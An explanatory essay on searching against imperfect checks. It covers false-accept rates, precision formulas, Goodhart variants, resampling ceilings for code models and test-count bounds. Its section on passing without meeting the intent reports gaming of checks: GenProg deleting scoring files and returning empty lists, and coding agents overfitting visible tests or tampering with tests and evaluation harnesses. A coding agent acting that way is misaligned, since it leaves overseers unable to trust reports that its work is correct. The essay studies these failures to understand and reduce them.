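# Searching against an imperfect check: how often the accepted candidate misses the intent

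## Candidates, checks and intent

Generate-and-test is a common way to solve problems by computer. A generator proposes answers, a test accepts or rejects each one, and the user takes one that passed. Programmers look for bug fixes this way, mathematicians look for proofs, and AI developers train language models with a similar loop. The method works well when testing an answer is much easier than finding one. But the test usually stands in for something the user can't test directly, so an answer can pass and still be wrong. How often that happens depends partly on the test and partly on the search method.

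One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems with tests attached, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The language model CodeGen-6B wrote this:

```
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The filter at the end is right, but `int(item)` wrongly cuts off everything after the decimal point. Given −1, 2.5 and 4, the function should return 2.5 and 4, but it returns 2 and 4. Given 0.5, it returns 0, which isn't positive. The function still passes HumanEval's own tests for this task because they contain only whole numbers, which `int` doesn't change. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give it as an example of code that passes the original tests but fails a longer set.

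The function is a *candidate*, an item that a search proposes. CodeGen-6B is the *generator*, the source of the candidates. The tests are the *check*, a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects each candidate, called a "verifier" in the technical literature. The *intent* is the property the check was meant to secure, here that the function returns the positive numbers unchanged. A candidate that passes the check without meeting the intent is a *false accept*, or false positive. The opposite mistake, rejecting a candidate that meets the intent, is a *false reject*, or false negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the example of a maths checker that compares answers as strings of characters, so it may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

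| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate meets the intent | true accept | false reject |
| Candidate misses the intent | false accept | true reject |

These terms cover a wide range of searches. A candidate can be a program, a proof, an exam answer, a plan or a trained model. The generator can be a language model, a plain enumeration of all possibilities or an evolutionary algorithm. Some checks compare a final answer with an answer key, some run the candidate and observe what it does, and some have a separate language model judge it.

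Intent is the least clear-cut of these terms because someone has to choose it. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept if a maths teacher wants valid reasoning, but not if the teacher only wants the answer. Sometimes nobody has chosen, as in another HumanEval task, which asks for a function that drops the words of odd length from a list and sorts the rest. Some candidates raise an error when the list is empty, while the longer tests require the function to return an empty list. The task description leaves that case open, so whether such a candidate is a false accept depends on how one reads it.

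Researchers who count false accepts also need a way to recognise them, and they normally use a second check that takes more resources to run. Stroebl and colleagues treat a program as correct if it passes the longer tests. They therefore count a program as correct even if it has a bug that the longer tests also miss, so this method tends to undercount false accepts.

Four quantities describe how a generator and a check behave together. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the generator's candidates that meet the intent. The *true-accept rate*, t, is the share of good candidates that the check accepts, and the *false-accept rate*, f, is the share of bad candidates that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that meet the intent, which is what matters to a user whose candidate has just passed. The false-accept rate depends on both the check and the mistakes the generator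 tends to make. For example, a test list with only whole numbers rejects every program that forgets to remove the negatives but accepts every program whose only mistake is cutting off decimals. Its f is therefore higher for a generator that mostly cuts off decimals than for one that mostly forgets to remove the negatives.

### Three ways to pass without meeting the intent

A bad candidate can pass because the check samples too little of its behaviour. The tests for the positive-numbers function, for example, correctly check whether it returns the right list, but they try too few lists. Behaviour here includes running time as well as output. Stroebl and colleagues also show a function that builds a sequence of numbers correctly and fails the longer tests only because its loop takes too long on large inputs. In principle, running the check on every possible input would eliminate false accepts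 of this sort.

That remedy doesn't help when the check accurately tests the wrong criterion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of computer evolution going wrong, several of them about GenProg. This system repairs a faulty program by making altered copies of it and favoring those that pass more tests as the starting point for further copies. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, using tests that measured whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, so it would pass on any input. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input.

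Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction for language models that grade answers against a written rubric. They separate verifier error, where the grader misapplies the rubric, from specification error, where the rubric has the wrong criteria, and they note that a better grader helps only with verifier error.

Finally, the candidate can interfere with the check. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With no files to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the others too, whereas a program that mishandles decimals gets only itself accepted. Neither extra inputs nor a better criterion would have helped much, because the candidate had changed the check itself. The remedy is to isolate candidates from the files and software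 used to judge them.

These distinctions predate language models that write code, but they apply to them too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists behaviours of coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code inside a software project. "Visible-test overfitting" means writing code that handles only the inputs and expected outputs in the tests the agent can see, which works because those tests sample too few cases. Two other behaviours are forms of interference. "Test-oracle tampering" means changing the tests or their expected outputs, and "evaluation-harness tampering" means changing the surrounding machinery that runs the tests.

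Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment that capped each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. The fault lay in the criterion, although the case resembles tampering with the measurement. The experiment measured processor time correctly, but the researchers cared about elapsed time.

### Three search procedures

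The candidate a user ends up with depends on both the check's verdicts and the procedure in which the check is used. Three procedures cover most of what people do in practice.

*First-pass search* draws candidates until one passes and returns that one.

```
repeat up to N times:
    c = next candidate from the generator
    if the check accepts c: return c
return nothing
```

A false reject adds one more draw to the search, while a false accept ends it and leaves the user with a bad candidate. Some systems draw all N candidates at once and pick one at random from those that passed. If the draws are independent, this has the same chance of returning a good candidate as drawing one at a time and stopping at the first that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses this equivalence in a proof.

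*Best-of-N* needs a check that gives a score instead of a yes or no.

```
draw N candidates from the generator
give each candidate a score
return the candidate with the highest score
```

Stroebl and colleagues call this ranking and reserve "verification" for accepting or rejecting each candidate separately, though they admit that the literature often blurs the two. Plain best-of-N always returns something. If all N candidates are bad, it returns the bad one with the highest score, which counts as a false accept even though the check itself accepted nothing. A user can reduce this risk by setting a minimum score. A pass-or-fail check is a score with two values, so best-of-N with such a check picks at random among the candidates that passed, if any did. The two procedures differ much only when the scores are fine-grained enough for a single candidate to stand out. Stuart Armstrong's "siren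 worlds" are possible futures that look wonderful to whoever inspects them but are in fact bad. They express a worry about this kind of choice when the candidates are whole plans.

*Adaptive search* uses earlier verdicts to decide what to propose next.

```
record = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    c = next candidate, chosen in the light of the record
    v = the check's verdict on c
    add c and v to the record
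return the candidate with the best verdict
```

GenProg works like this, with the surviving population as its record. So does reinforcement learning on checked answers. In the version Gupta and Joshi survey, a language model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that did better than their group more likely. The record is stored in the model's parameters, and the developer usually keeps the trained model at the end rather than any single answer.

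The generator doesn't change during first-pass search or best-of-N, so a mistake like cutting off decimals is as likely on the thousandth draw as on the first. In an adaptive search, the next proposals will resemble the candidate that passed, even if it passed wrongly. This matters more if the generator can reproduce what caused the false accept. An *exploitable error* is a false accept whose trigger the generator can learn to produce at will. For example, "return an empty list" is an easy trigger to learn, but there is no trigger to learn if the check wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred at random.

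The three procedures return false accepts at different rates even with the same generator and the same check. Iyengar's formulas show why the two simpler ones differ. When first-pass search returns a candidate, the chance that it is good is the precision averaged over everything the check accepts. For best-of-N with a large N, that chance depends on the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. Neither figure is enough for adaptive search, because the mix of candidates changes during the search, and p and f can change with it.

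### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People now apply his name to almost any case in which pursuing a measure stops serving the purpose behind it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. It calls the measure the "proxy" and what the person choosing wants the "goal". Here, the check is the proxy and the intent is the goal.

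- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, so the chosen candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches candidates unlike the ones on which people saw the proxy track the goal, and out there the relationship may not hold.
- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that doesn't pass through the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades and nobody learns any more than before.
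- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the fact that somebody is selecting on the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model is very close to a check. It accepts whatever scores at or above a threshold on the proxy and discards the rest. They note that this selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. Both can therefore still occur in a first-pass or best-of-N search with a fixed generator and a well-isolated check. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

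The deleted target files fit the causal variant best, because deleting them raised the score without improving the programs. Whether such a case could also be adversarial depends on the definition. Manheim and Garrabrant require an agent with goals of its own, which rules out GenProg because it only makes random changes and scores them with tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applies the four variants to language models trained against a learned score, requires only that the model actively manipulate the proxy. Under that looser definition, a coding agent that rewrites its own tests is adversarial whatever its goals are.

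## How often the first accepted candidate is wrong

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are good. The check accepts every good candidate and one in ten bad ones, so it accepts 100 good candidates and 90 bad ones. It is right about 910 of the 1,000 candidates, but only 100 of the 190 it accepts are good, a precision of 53%.

The same count works for any generator and check. A share tp of all candidates is good and passes, and a share f(1 − p) is bad and passes. Dividing tp by the sum of the two gives the precision, which is a case of Bayes' rule:

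```
precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))
```

With t = 1 and f = 0.1, the precision depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate p | Precision | Average draws until something passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 9.9 |

The check is the same in all four rows. The last column shows why a user might not notice the problem. At a base rate of 0.001, a good candidate turns up once in 1,000 draws on average, but the search stops after about ten because a false accept ends it. The search seems to have succeeded fairly quickly, but the accepted candidate is wrong 99 times out of 100.

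The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

```
odds that an accepted candidate is good = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)
```

A check with t = 1 and f = 0.1 multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by ten. Even odds become ten to one, but odds of 1 to 999 only become about 1 to 100. An accepted candidate is more likely right than wrong only if tp exceeds f(1 − p). When good candidates are rare and the check accepts nearly all of them, this means roughly that f must be below p, and 90% precision requires f to be at most about a ninth of p.

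False rejects do less damage than false accepts. A check that rejects half of the good candidates halves the odds that an accepted candidate is good, just as doubling f does. If a check never accepts a bad candidate, its precision is 100%, and false rejects only make the search longer.

### What more draws change

First-pass search returns a good candidate on draw k if the check rejects the first k − 1 candidates and the next one is both good and accepted. Write a for tp, the chance that a draw is good and passes, and s for a + f(1 − p), the chance that a draw passes at all. The chance of returning a good candidate on exactly draw k is then (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over the first N draws gives a formula that Iyengar derives as the single-generator case of a more general one:

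```
chance of returning a good candidate within N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

The first factor, a/s, is the precision again and doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes within N draws, which rises towards 1 as N grows. On a single problem, more draws therefore raise the chance of returning a candidate, but not the chance that a returned candidate is correct. The search's success rate can't exceed the precision, however large N is.

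Here is the example from the start of the section, with p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.1. The last column shows the same search with a perfect check.

| Draws allowed | Returns a good candidate | Returns a bad candidate | Returns nothing | Good candidate, if f were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% | 53% | 27% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 65% |
| 30 | 53% | 47% | under 1% | 96% |

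If we count only successes, the imperfect check does almost as well as the perfect one at three draws but is 43 points behind at thirty. Iyengar explains this by proving that the shortfall is never more than N × f(1 − p), the expected number of false accepts in the whole batch. A developer who tests a search with only a few draws may therefore see no sign of the ceiling.

The formula also implies that once a candidate has passed, further draws on that problem are wasted. In a simulation on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass succeeded as often as drawing the whole planned batch and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

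With a single draw, a check can't raise the success rate, because the chance of returning a good candidate is tp and t is at most 1. Iyengar reports a coding agent that solved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, with one attempt per issue. Filtering those attempts through a language model that judged the patches lowered this to 25.1%, so the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the good patches. The user also gets fewer bad patches, but that only matters if a bad patch is worse than no patch. The same filter became useful once the agent had several attempts per issue.

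All of this assumes that the draws are independent given the problem. Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't model duplicated or near-duplicated answers, which may bias its predictions, especially when N is large. He tested its accuracy by fitting it to a small pilot sample and predicting success out to 8,192 draws. With a simulated check, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, against 7.6 for a power-law curve, which keeps predicting growth after success has levelled off. But the simulated check was built to fit the formula. With real program tests on CodeContests, the errors were closer, at 2.1 points against 2.8. Success rates with real tests do seem to level off roughly as the formula predicts, although a simple curve fit forecasts them nearly as well.

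### Measured false-accept rates

An f of 0.1 is about right for some checks and far too optimistic for others. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured three kinds of check on answers from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The paper is about checks whose rejections are trustworthy but whose acceptances aren't. For the programming problems, the check is a few public tests. For the logic puzzles, a program confirms that the answer has the right format and uses only permitted values, without solving the puzzle. For the olympiad problems, the model looks for errors in its own answer and passes it if it finds none. The ranges below cover both models.

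| Check | Problem set | False-accept rate f | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public program tests | CodeContests | 9% | 20–21% |
| Public program tests | LiveCodeBench | 11–12% | 24–26% |
| Public program tests | TACO | 12–18% | 65–67% |
| Constraint checks | ZebraLogic | 44–65% | 73–78% |
| Model checking itself | OlympiadBench | 88–91% | 44–46% |

The two right-hand columns don't rise together. The TACO tests have a fairly low f, but about two thirds of the programs they accept are wrong. Because the public tests never reject a correct program (t = 1), the base rate can be calculated from the precision formula. For Qwen3-4B, it is about 6% on TACO and 25% on CodeContests. If the model had solved TACO problems as often as CodeContests problems, only about 27% of the programs accepted by the TACO tests would have been wrong. Most of the gap between the two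 problem sets therefore comes from problem difficulty, and only a little from test quality.

On OlympiadBench, 46% of the accepted answers are wrong, a smaller share than on TACO, but the check did almost nothing to lower it. The same arithmetic gives a base rate of about 50% for Qwen3-4B, so roughly half of its answers were wrong before the check, and the user was relying on the generator. The precision of a check depends partly on how easy the problems are, so it doesn't show by itself how much the check helped.

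Separate language models do somewhat better as judges. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight of them marked answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.8, so if 50% of all answers are right, 65% of the accepted ones are. Passing public program tests with an f of 9% multiplies the odds by about 11.

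Xu and colleagues took their measurements before any training on the check's verdicts, and such training can raise f. The value of f also varies a lot between problems, which a single figure doesn't show. Iyengar found that the public tests in CodeContests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few. The base rate varies at least as much, and this changes the results of running the same search on a whole set of problems.

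### Long searches collect the hard problems

Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of solving each of half its problems on any draw (p = 0.5) and can't solve the other half at all (p = 0). If the check has t = 1 and f = 0.1 on every problem, an accepted answer is good 91% of the time on the solvable problems and always bad on the rest. Under the formula, neither figure depends on the number of draws.

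The mix of solvable and impossible problems among the accepted answers changes as the search runs longer, though. With one draw per problem, 55% of the solvable problems produce an accepted answer, compared with 10% of the impossible ones. Among 200 problems, the solvable half produces 50 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the impossible half produces 10 bad ones. So 15 of the 65 accepted answers, or 23%, are wrong. If the search continues until every problem has an accepted answer, the solvable half produces about 91 good answers and 9 bad ones, and the impossible half produces 100 bad ones. About 55% of the accepted answers are then wrong.

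| Draws allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 23% |
| 3 | 59% | 30% |
| 10 | 83% | 45% |
| no limit | 100% | 55% |

The later an answer passes, the more likely it is to be wrong, even though each draw is independent of the ones before. An answer that passes on the first draw is wrong 23% of the time, compared with 47% on the third draw and 99% on the tenth. By the tenth draw, nearly all the solvable problems have dropped out, and almost all the remaining searches can end only in a false accept.

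Real problem sets are often split in roughly this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. According to Iyengar, the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second generator may not help much, because both this model and Google's Gemma-7B fail on 38 of the same 128 problems more than 95% of the time.

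Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect of long searches directly. They sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a language model needed before the check had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. They then had human experts mark a random sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to a language-model judge |
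|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

The judge in the last column is DS-R1-Qwen-32B. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B-IT, flagged even fewer false accepts, from 7% to 13%. Both judges reproduce the trend but miss more than half of the false accepts that the experts identified, so a developer who audits a check with another language model is likely to underestimate f. Rao and colleagues call many of these false accepts "lucky guesses", meaning right final answers reached by broken logic. The rates would be lower for someone who only wants the final answer.

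They also prove that the trend has to appear under simple assumptions. The check accepts every good answer and has the same f on every problem. Before the search, every base rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that an answer is wrong, given that it was the first to pass and came on draw N, then always increases with N. Their integral works out to a short expression:

```
chance that a first pass on draw N is wrong = Nf / (1 + Nf)
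```

With f = 0.1, the chance that the first pass is wrong is 9% if it comes on the first draw, 50% on the tenth and 91% on the hundredth. So a user who doesn't know how hard a problem is should start to distrust a pass once the search has run for about 1/f draws. An f of around 0.17 would give 25%, 37% and 52% for the three groups in the table, close to what the experts found. This is only mild support, because the groups weren't defined by the first pass alone and nobody had measured f separately.

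The proof depends on f being the same for every question. Iyengar found that for the judges on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both t and f varied with question difficulty. Long searches would do less harm than the formula predicts if a check were much stricter on hard questions, and more harm if it were more lenient on them.

### Can a weak model sample its way to the level of a strong one?

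Interest in resampling grew out of measurements of *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is good. Coverage keeps rising over thousands of draws. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98%, which suggests that a cheap model with a large enough budget could replace an expensive one. But under this measure, a problem counts as solved even if nobody can pick out the good candidate. When Iyengar took the most common answer instead, success on the same problems stayed near 43%.

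Stroebl and colleagues tested whether weaker models can match stronger ones by resampling against an imperfect check. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then judged correctness with the longer tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They had at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task, from models ranging from weak ones such as Cohere's Command Light to GPT-4o.

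For each model, they compared single-sample accuracy with the accuracy the model would reach with an unlimited budget. Single-sample accuracy is the share of the model's programs that pass the longer tests, which is p averaged over the tasks. By the ceiling formula, the unlimited-budget accuracy is the precision averaged over the tasks, so it can be estimated without running an unlimited search.

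Unlimited-budget accuracy rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy on both benchmarks. Among the programs that passed, weaker models had a larger share of false accepts. Several of these models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o program at any budget, even though they may look just as good on the original tests. This result depends on the tests, so it needn't hold for weak models in general. Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests had a precision below 90%, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks.

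Two features of the data make the numbers somewhat uncertain. First, some weak models never produced a passing program for certain tasks, so their precision on those tasks is unknown. Command Light still had many such tasks after writing 1,000 programs for each. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also reported bounds that assume any passing programs on those tasks would have been all correct or all wrong. Second, the longer tests have faults. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the longer ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the longer tests handled large numbers, and the researchers dropped those tasks. This filter would have missed a fault that rejected only some correct programs, and such a fault would have inflated the count of false accepts.

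### The best number of draws

A wrong program that passes its tests is often worse than no program, because somebody may deploy it, but standard accuracy figures count the two as equally bad. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each good program, a value of 0 to a search that found nothing, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to each false accept. They shuffled the 200 programs for each HumanEval task 1,000 times, ran first-pass search with every limit up to 200 draws, and averaged the results.

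When the penalty for a false accept was four times the reward for a good program, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. The calculation ignored the computation each draw uses, so the limit comes entirely from the risk of false accepts. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of draws for a weak model was zero.

On a single problem, precision doesn't depend on N. If a false accept does c times as much harm as a correct program does good, returning an accepted candidate is worthwhile when precision is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. A user who knew the precision would therefore either keep drawing until something passes or never start. A limit in between makes sense because the user doesn't know whether the problem's precision is above that threshold. Stroebl and colleagues found that a given model solved most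 tasks either nearly always or almost never. Candidates accepted early are mostly good programs for the easy tasks, and those accepted later are mostly false accepts on the hard tasks.

Their theoretical model makes this concrete. It has two kinds of task, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 58% | 42% |
| Base rate p | 0.87 | 0.13 |
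| False-accept rate f | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Precision, with t = 1 | 96% | 37% |

The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 16% with one draw per task to 28% with no limit on draws. If a false accept does as much harm as a good program does good, the best limit is two draws. The first draw gains 0.45 per task overall, since most of the value is in the easy tasks, and the second gains 0.02 because a few easy tasks remain unsolved. Each draw on a hard task loses 0.09 on average, because false accepts there outnumber good programs, and from the third draw on these losses are larger than the gains on the easy tasks. If a false accept does twice as much harm, the best limit is one draw, and at ten times the harm it's better not to search at all.

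Returns fall off more sharply for some models than for others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false accepts climbed steeply with the number of draws. It climbed slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on draws was much higher for them when a false accept did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues report finding no intuitive reason for this difference.

In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules about variable names, line length or comments. False accepts, which passed only the original tests, broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule. A program's style might therefore give users some warning that it is wrong, although the experiment didn't test style as a filter.

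The study covers only short programming tasks and tests written by people. Those tests rejected no correct programs, but tests written by a language model probably would. The researchers tried only one set of prompts and didn't check whether the models had seen the benchmark tasks in training. They also don't know how much harm a false accept would do in any real deployment, so the five-draw limit isn't general advice. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their numbers won't hold for current ones. Despite these limits, the ceiling formula holds whenever f is above zero and the generator stays the same.

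### Stronger generators and fixed checks

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis and got what looks like the opposite result. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false-accept rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between single-sample accuracy and this rate was 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orderings. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

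The two papers use "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar's is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues plotted how often a passing program is right, so their false positives are a share of the programs that pass. A stronger model can have a higher f and still have better precision because its base rate is much higher. Suppose the base rate is 10% for a weak model and 90% for a strong one, and t = 1 for both. If the weak model had the lowest f from Iyengar's analysis and the strong model had the highest, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

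The reason f should rise with strength is less certain. A strong model's wrong programs may be nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's may often fail on any input. Alternatively, a strong model may make most of its remaining mistakes on tasks where the original tests are poor. Either way, an f measured on one generator is too low for a stronger one.

Iyengar used the HumanEval and MBPP programs and verdicts that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so his results on those benchmarks aren't independent confirmation. His new evidence comes from CodeContests, where he ran 80,403 programs himself against the public tests and then against all the tests. The false-accept rates of the three generators there were in the same order as their strength. Three generators is a small sample, but the problems are harder and the programs come from a different source.

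He also found that the effect works differently when a check accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. He compared wrong MATH-500 answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1, using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With the threshold fixed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and a stricter threshold for that model cancelled this out.

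That correction needs a labelled sample of right answers from each generator, and it applies when candidates are selected by a threshold, not when the highest-scoring one is taken. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so Iyengar recommends measuring their error rates again whenever the generator changes.

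## When the search space is too large for the check

Even a low false-accept rate lets many bad candidates through if the search space is large enough. If each bad program has one chance in a thousand of passing the tests, about a thousand out of a million bad programs will pass. More tests would lower the false-accept rate, and a short counting argument gives a sufficient number of tests for a space of a given size.

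### How many tests are enough

Let H be the number of candidates in the search space, and suppose each bad candidate fails a randomly drawn test with probability at least e. A bad candidate then passes one test with probability at most 1 − e, and passes m independent tests with probability at most (1 − e)^m. Since at most H candidates are bad:

```
expected number of false accepts ≤ H × (1 − e)^m
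```

The probability that at least one bad candidate passes can't be higher than this expected number. To keep that probability at or below d, it's therefore enough to make H × (1 − e)^m no larger than d. Because 1 − e is at most exp(−e), this holds whenever H × exp(−em) is at most d. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

```
m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/d)) / e
```

*Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on machine learning theory, proves the bound this way. The idea comes from a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, also called *Occam's razor*. In this theory, the candidates are rules that sort examples into two classes, and the tests are examples whose class is already known.

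For a space of 2^20 candidates (about a million), with e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, ln H is 13.9 and ln(1/d) is 3.0, so 169 tests are enough. The table shows what happens with fewer tests.

| Tests | Chance that one bad candidate passes, at most | Expected false accepts in the whole space, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 44,000 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 1,900 |
| 90 | 0.008% | 80 |
| 120 | 0.0003% | 3.4 |
| 169 | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

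Thirty tests would be a reasonable check on a single program, since a bad program would pass at most 4% of the time. If the same tests were run on a million programs, about 44,000 bad programs could pass.

Doubling the size of the space adds about seven tests to the requirement. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so the number of tests grows in proportion to length. For all programs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), the formula gives roughly 7,000 tests. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* works through a smaller case, where the candidates are rules such as "A is true and D is false" over 30 yes-or-no variables. There are about 206 trillion such rules, but 752 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

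The name "Occam's razor" refers to the preference for simple explanations. A short program that passes many tests is unlikely to have passed by luck, because there are few short programs. But the proof uses only the number of candidates, so it would work equally well for a fixed list of a million long programs.

### What the bound assumes

The tests must be random draws from the same inputs on which the program will be judged. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues draw examples independently from one fixed probability distribution over inputs and measure error on that same distribution (*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, 1989). The HumanEval tests for the positive-numbers function don't meet this condition because they contain only whole numbers. For the `int` bug, e is 0 on such tests, so no number of them would catch it.

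This argument counts a candidate as bad only if it fails on at least a fraction e of inputs. With e = 0.1, the guarantee doesn't cover a program that fails on one input in a million. Setting e to one in a million would cover it, but the example above would then need about 17 million tests instead of 169.

These results also require the expected outputs to be right. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes their setting as constrained, with "noiseless" and independent samples. In software, a noisy test has a wrong expected output, so it rejects correct programs and accepts any that make the same mistake.

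Finally, the tests must be independent of the candidates, so someone has to fix the search space before drawing the tests. The search can then choose among the candidates in any way, even after looking at the tests, because the bound covers every candidate in the space. The check becomes unreliable when a generator can copy the tests into its programs. *Occam's Razor* points out that a learner can always fit its examples by storing them in a table, and that nobody would expect such a table to predict anything.

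More tests don't solve this. If storing a test takes 20 bits, a table of m tests takes 20m bits, and a space that contains all such tables has ln H of about 14m. The formula then requires m to be at least 14m/e, which is impossible because e is at most 1. The chapter's general theorem therefore requires the length of the chosen rule to grow more slowly than the number of examples. Drawing new tests after the search has picked its candidate avoids the problem, because H is 1 for those tests.

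Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound is often far too cautious. It counts two programs separately even if they behave identically, and it treats every bad candidate as being as hard to catch as the hardest one. With infinitely many candidates it gives no answer, although a modest number of examples may be enough. Blumer and colleagues show this with the task of learning which men have a "medium build", defined by a range of heights and a range of weights. There are infinitely many such pairs of ranges, but a learner that picks the smallest ranges containing all the positive examples needs only about 176 examples for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Their paper replaces the count of candidates with the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can sort into two classes in every possible way. This dimension is 4 for pairs of ranges.

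A search with fewer tests than the counting formula requires may therefore still be safe, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Which candidate comes first

Suppose a space contains G good candidates that pass the check and F false accepts. A search in random order returns a good one with probability G/(G + F), which is the precision formula written with counts. Enlarging the space often adds many false accepts but few or no good candidates. With one good program and 44,000 false accepts, a random search would almost never return the good one.

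Few searches are purely random, though, and a bad candidate that would pass the check does no harm if the search reaches a good one first. Suppose each bad candidate has a 4% chance of passing, independently of the others, as in the example with 30 tests. If the good candidate is the tenth one checked, it is the first to pass 68% of the time. If it is the hundredth, it is the first about 1% of the time. The number of candidates after it doesn't affect these odds.

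Some search methods automatically try simple candidates first. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, describes a bottom-up search that starts with the smallest expressions in a programming language and combines them into larger ones. It returns the first program that fits a set of input-output examples, which is also the smallest that fits.

The shortest formula that passes the check isn't always the right one. One of Solar-Lezama's problems is to find the lower end of a range after multiplying the range by a number c. If the range goes from a to b and c is negative, the answer is b × c. Multiplying the range from 8 to 11 by −1 gives a lower end of −11, which fits both b × c and −b. A search that had only this example and tried shorter formulas first would return −b, which is wrong for every negative c except −1.

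Bottom-up search can also discard the correct program. To save time, it keeps only one program from each group of programs that give the same outputs on the examples. A correct program and a false accept both fit all the examples, so they are in the same group and only one of them is kept.

Simplest-first search offers some protection against lookup tables. If each test takes 20 bits to store and a real solution takes 400 bits, the table is longer than the solution once there are more than 20 tests. The search then reaches the solution first, unless some other shortcut is shorter than the solution.

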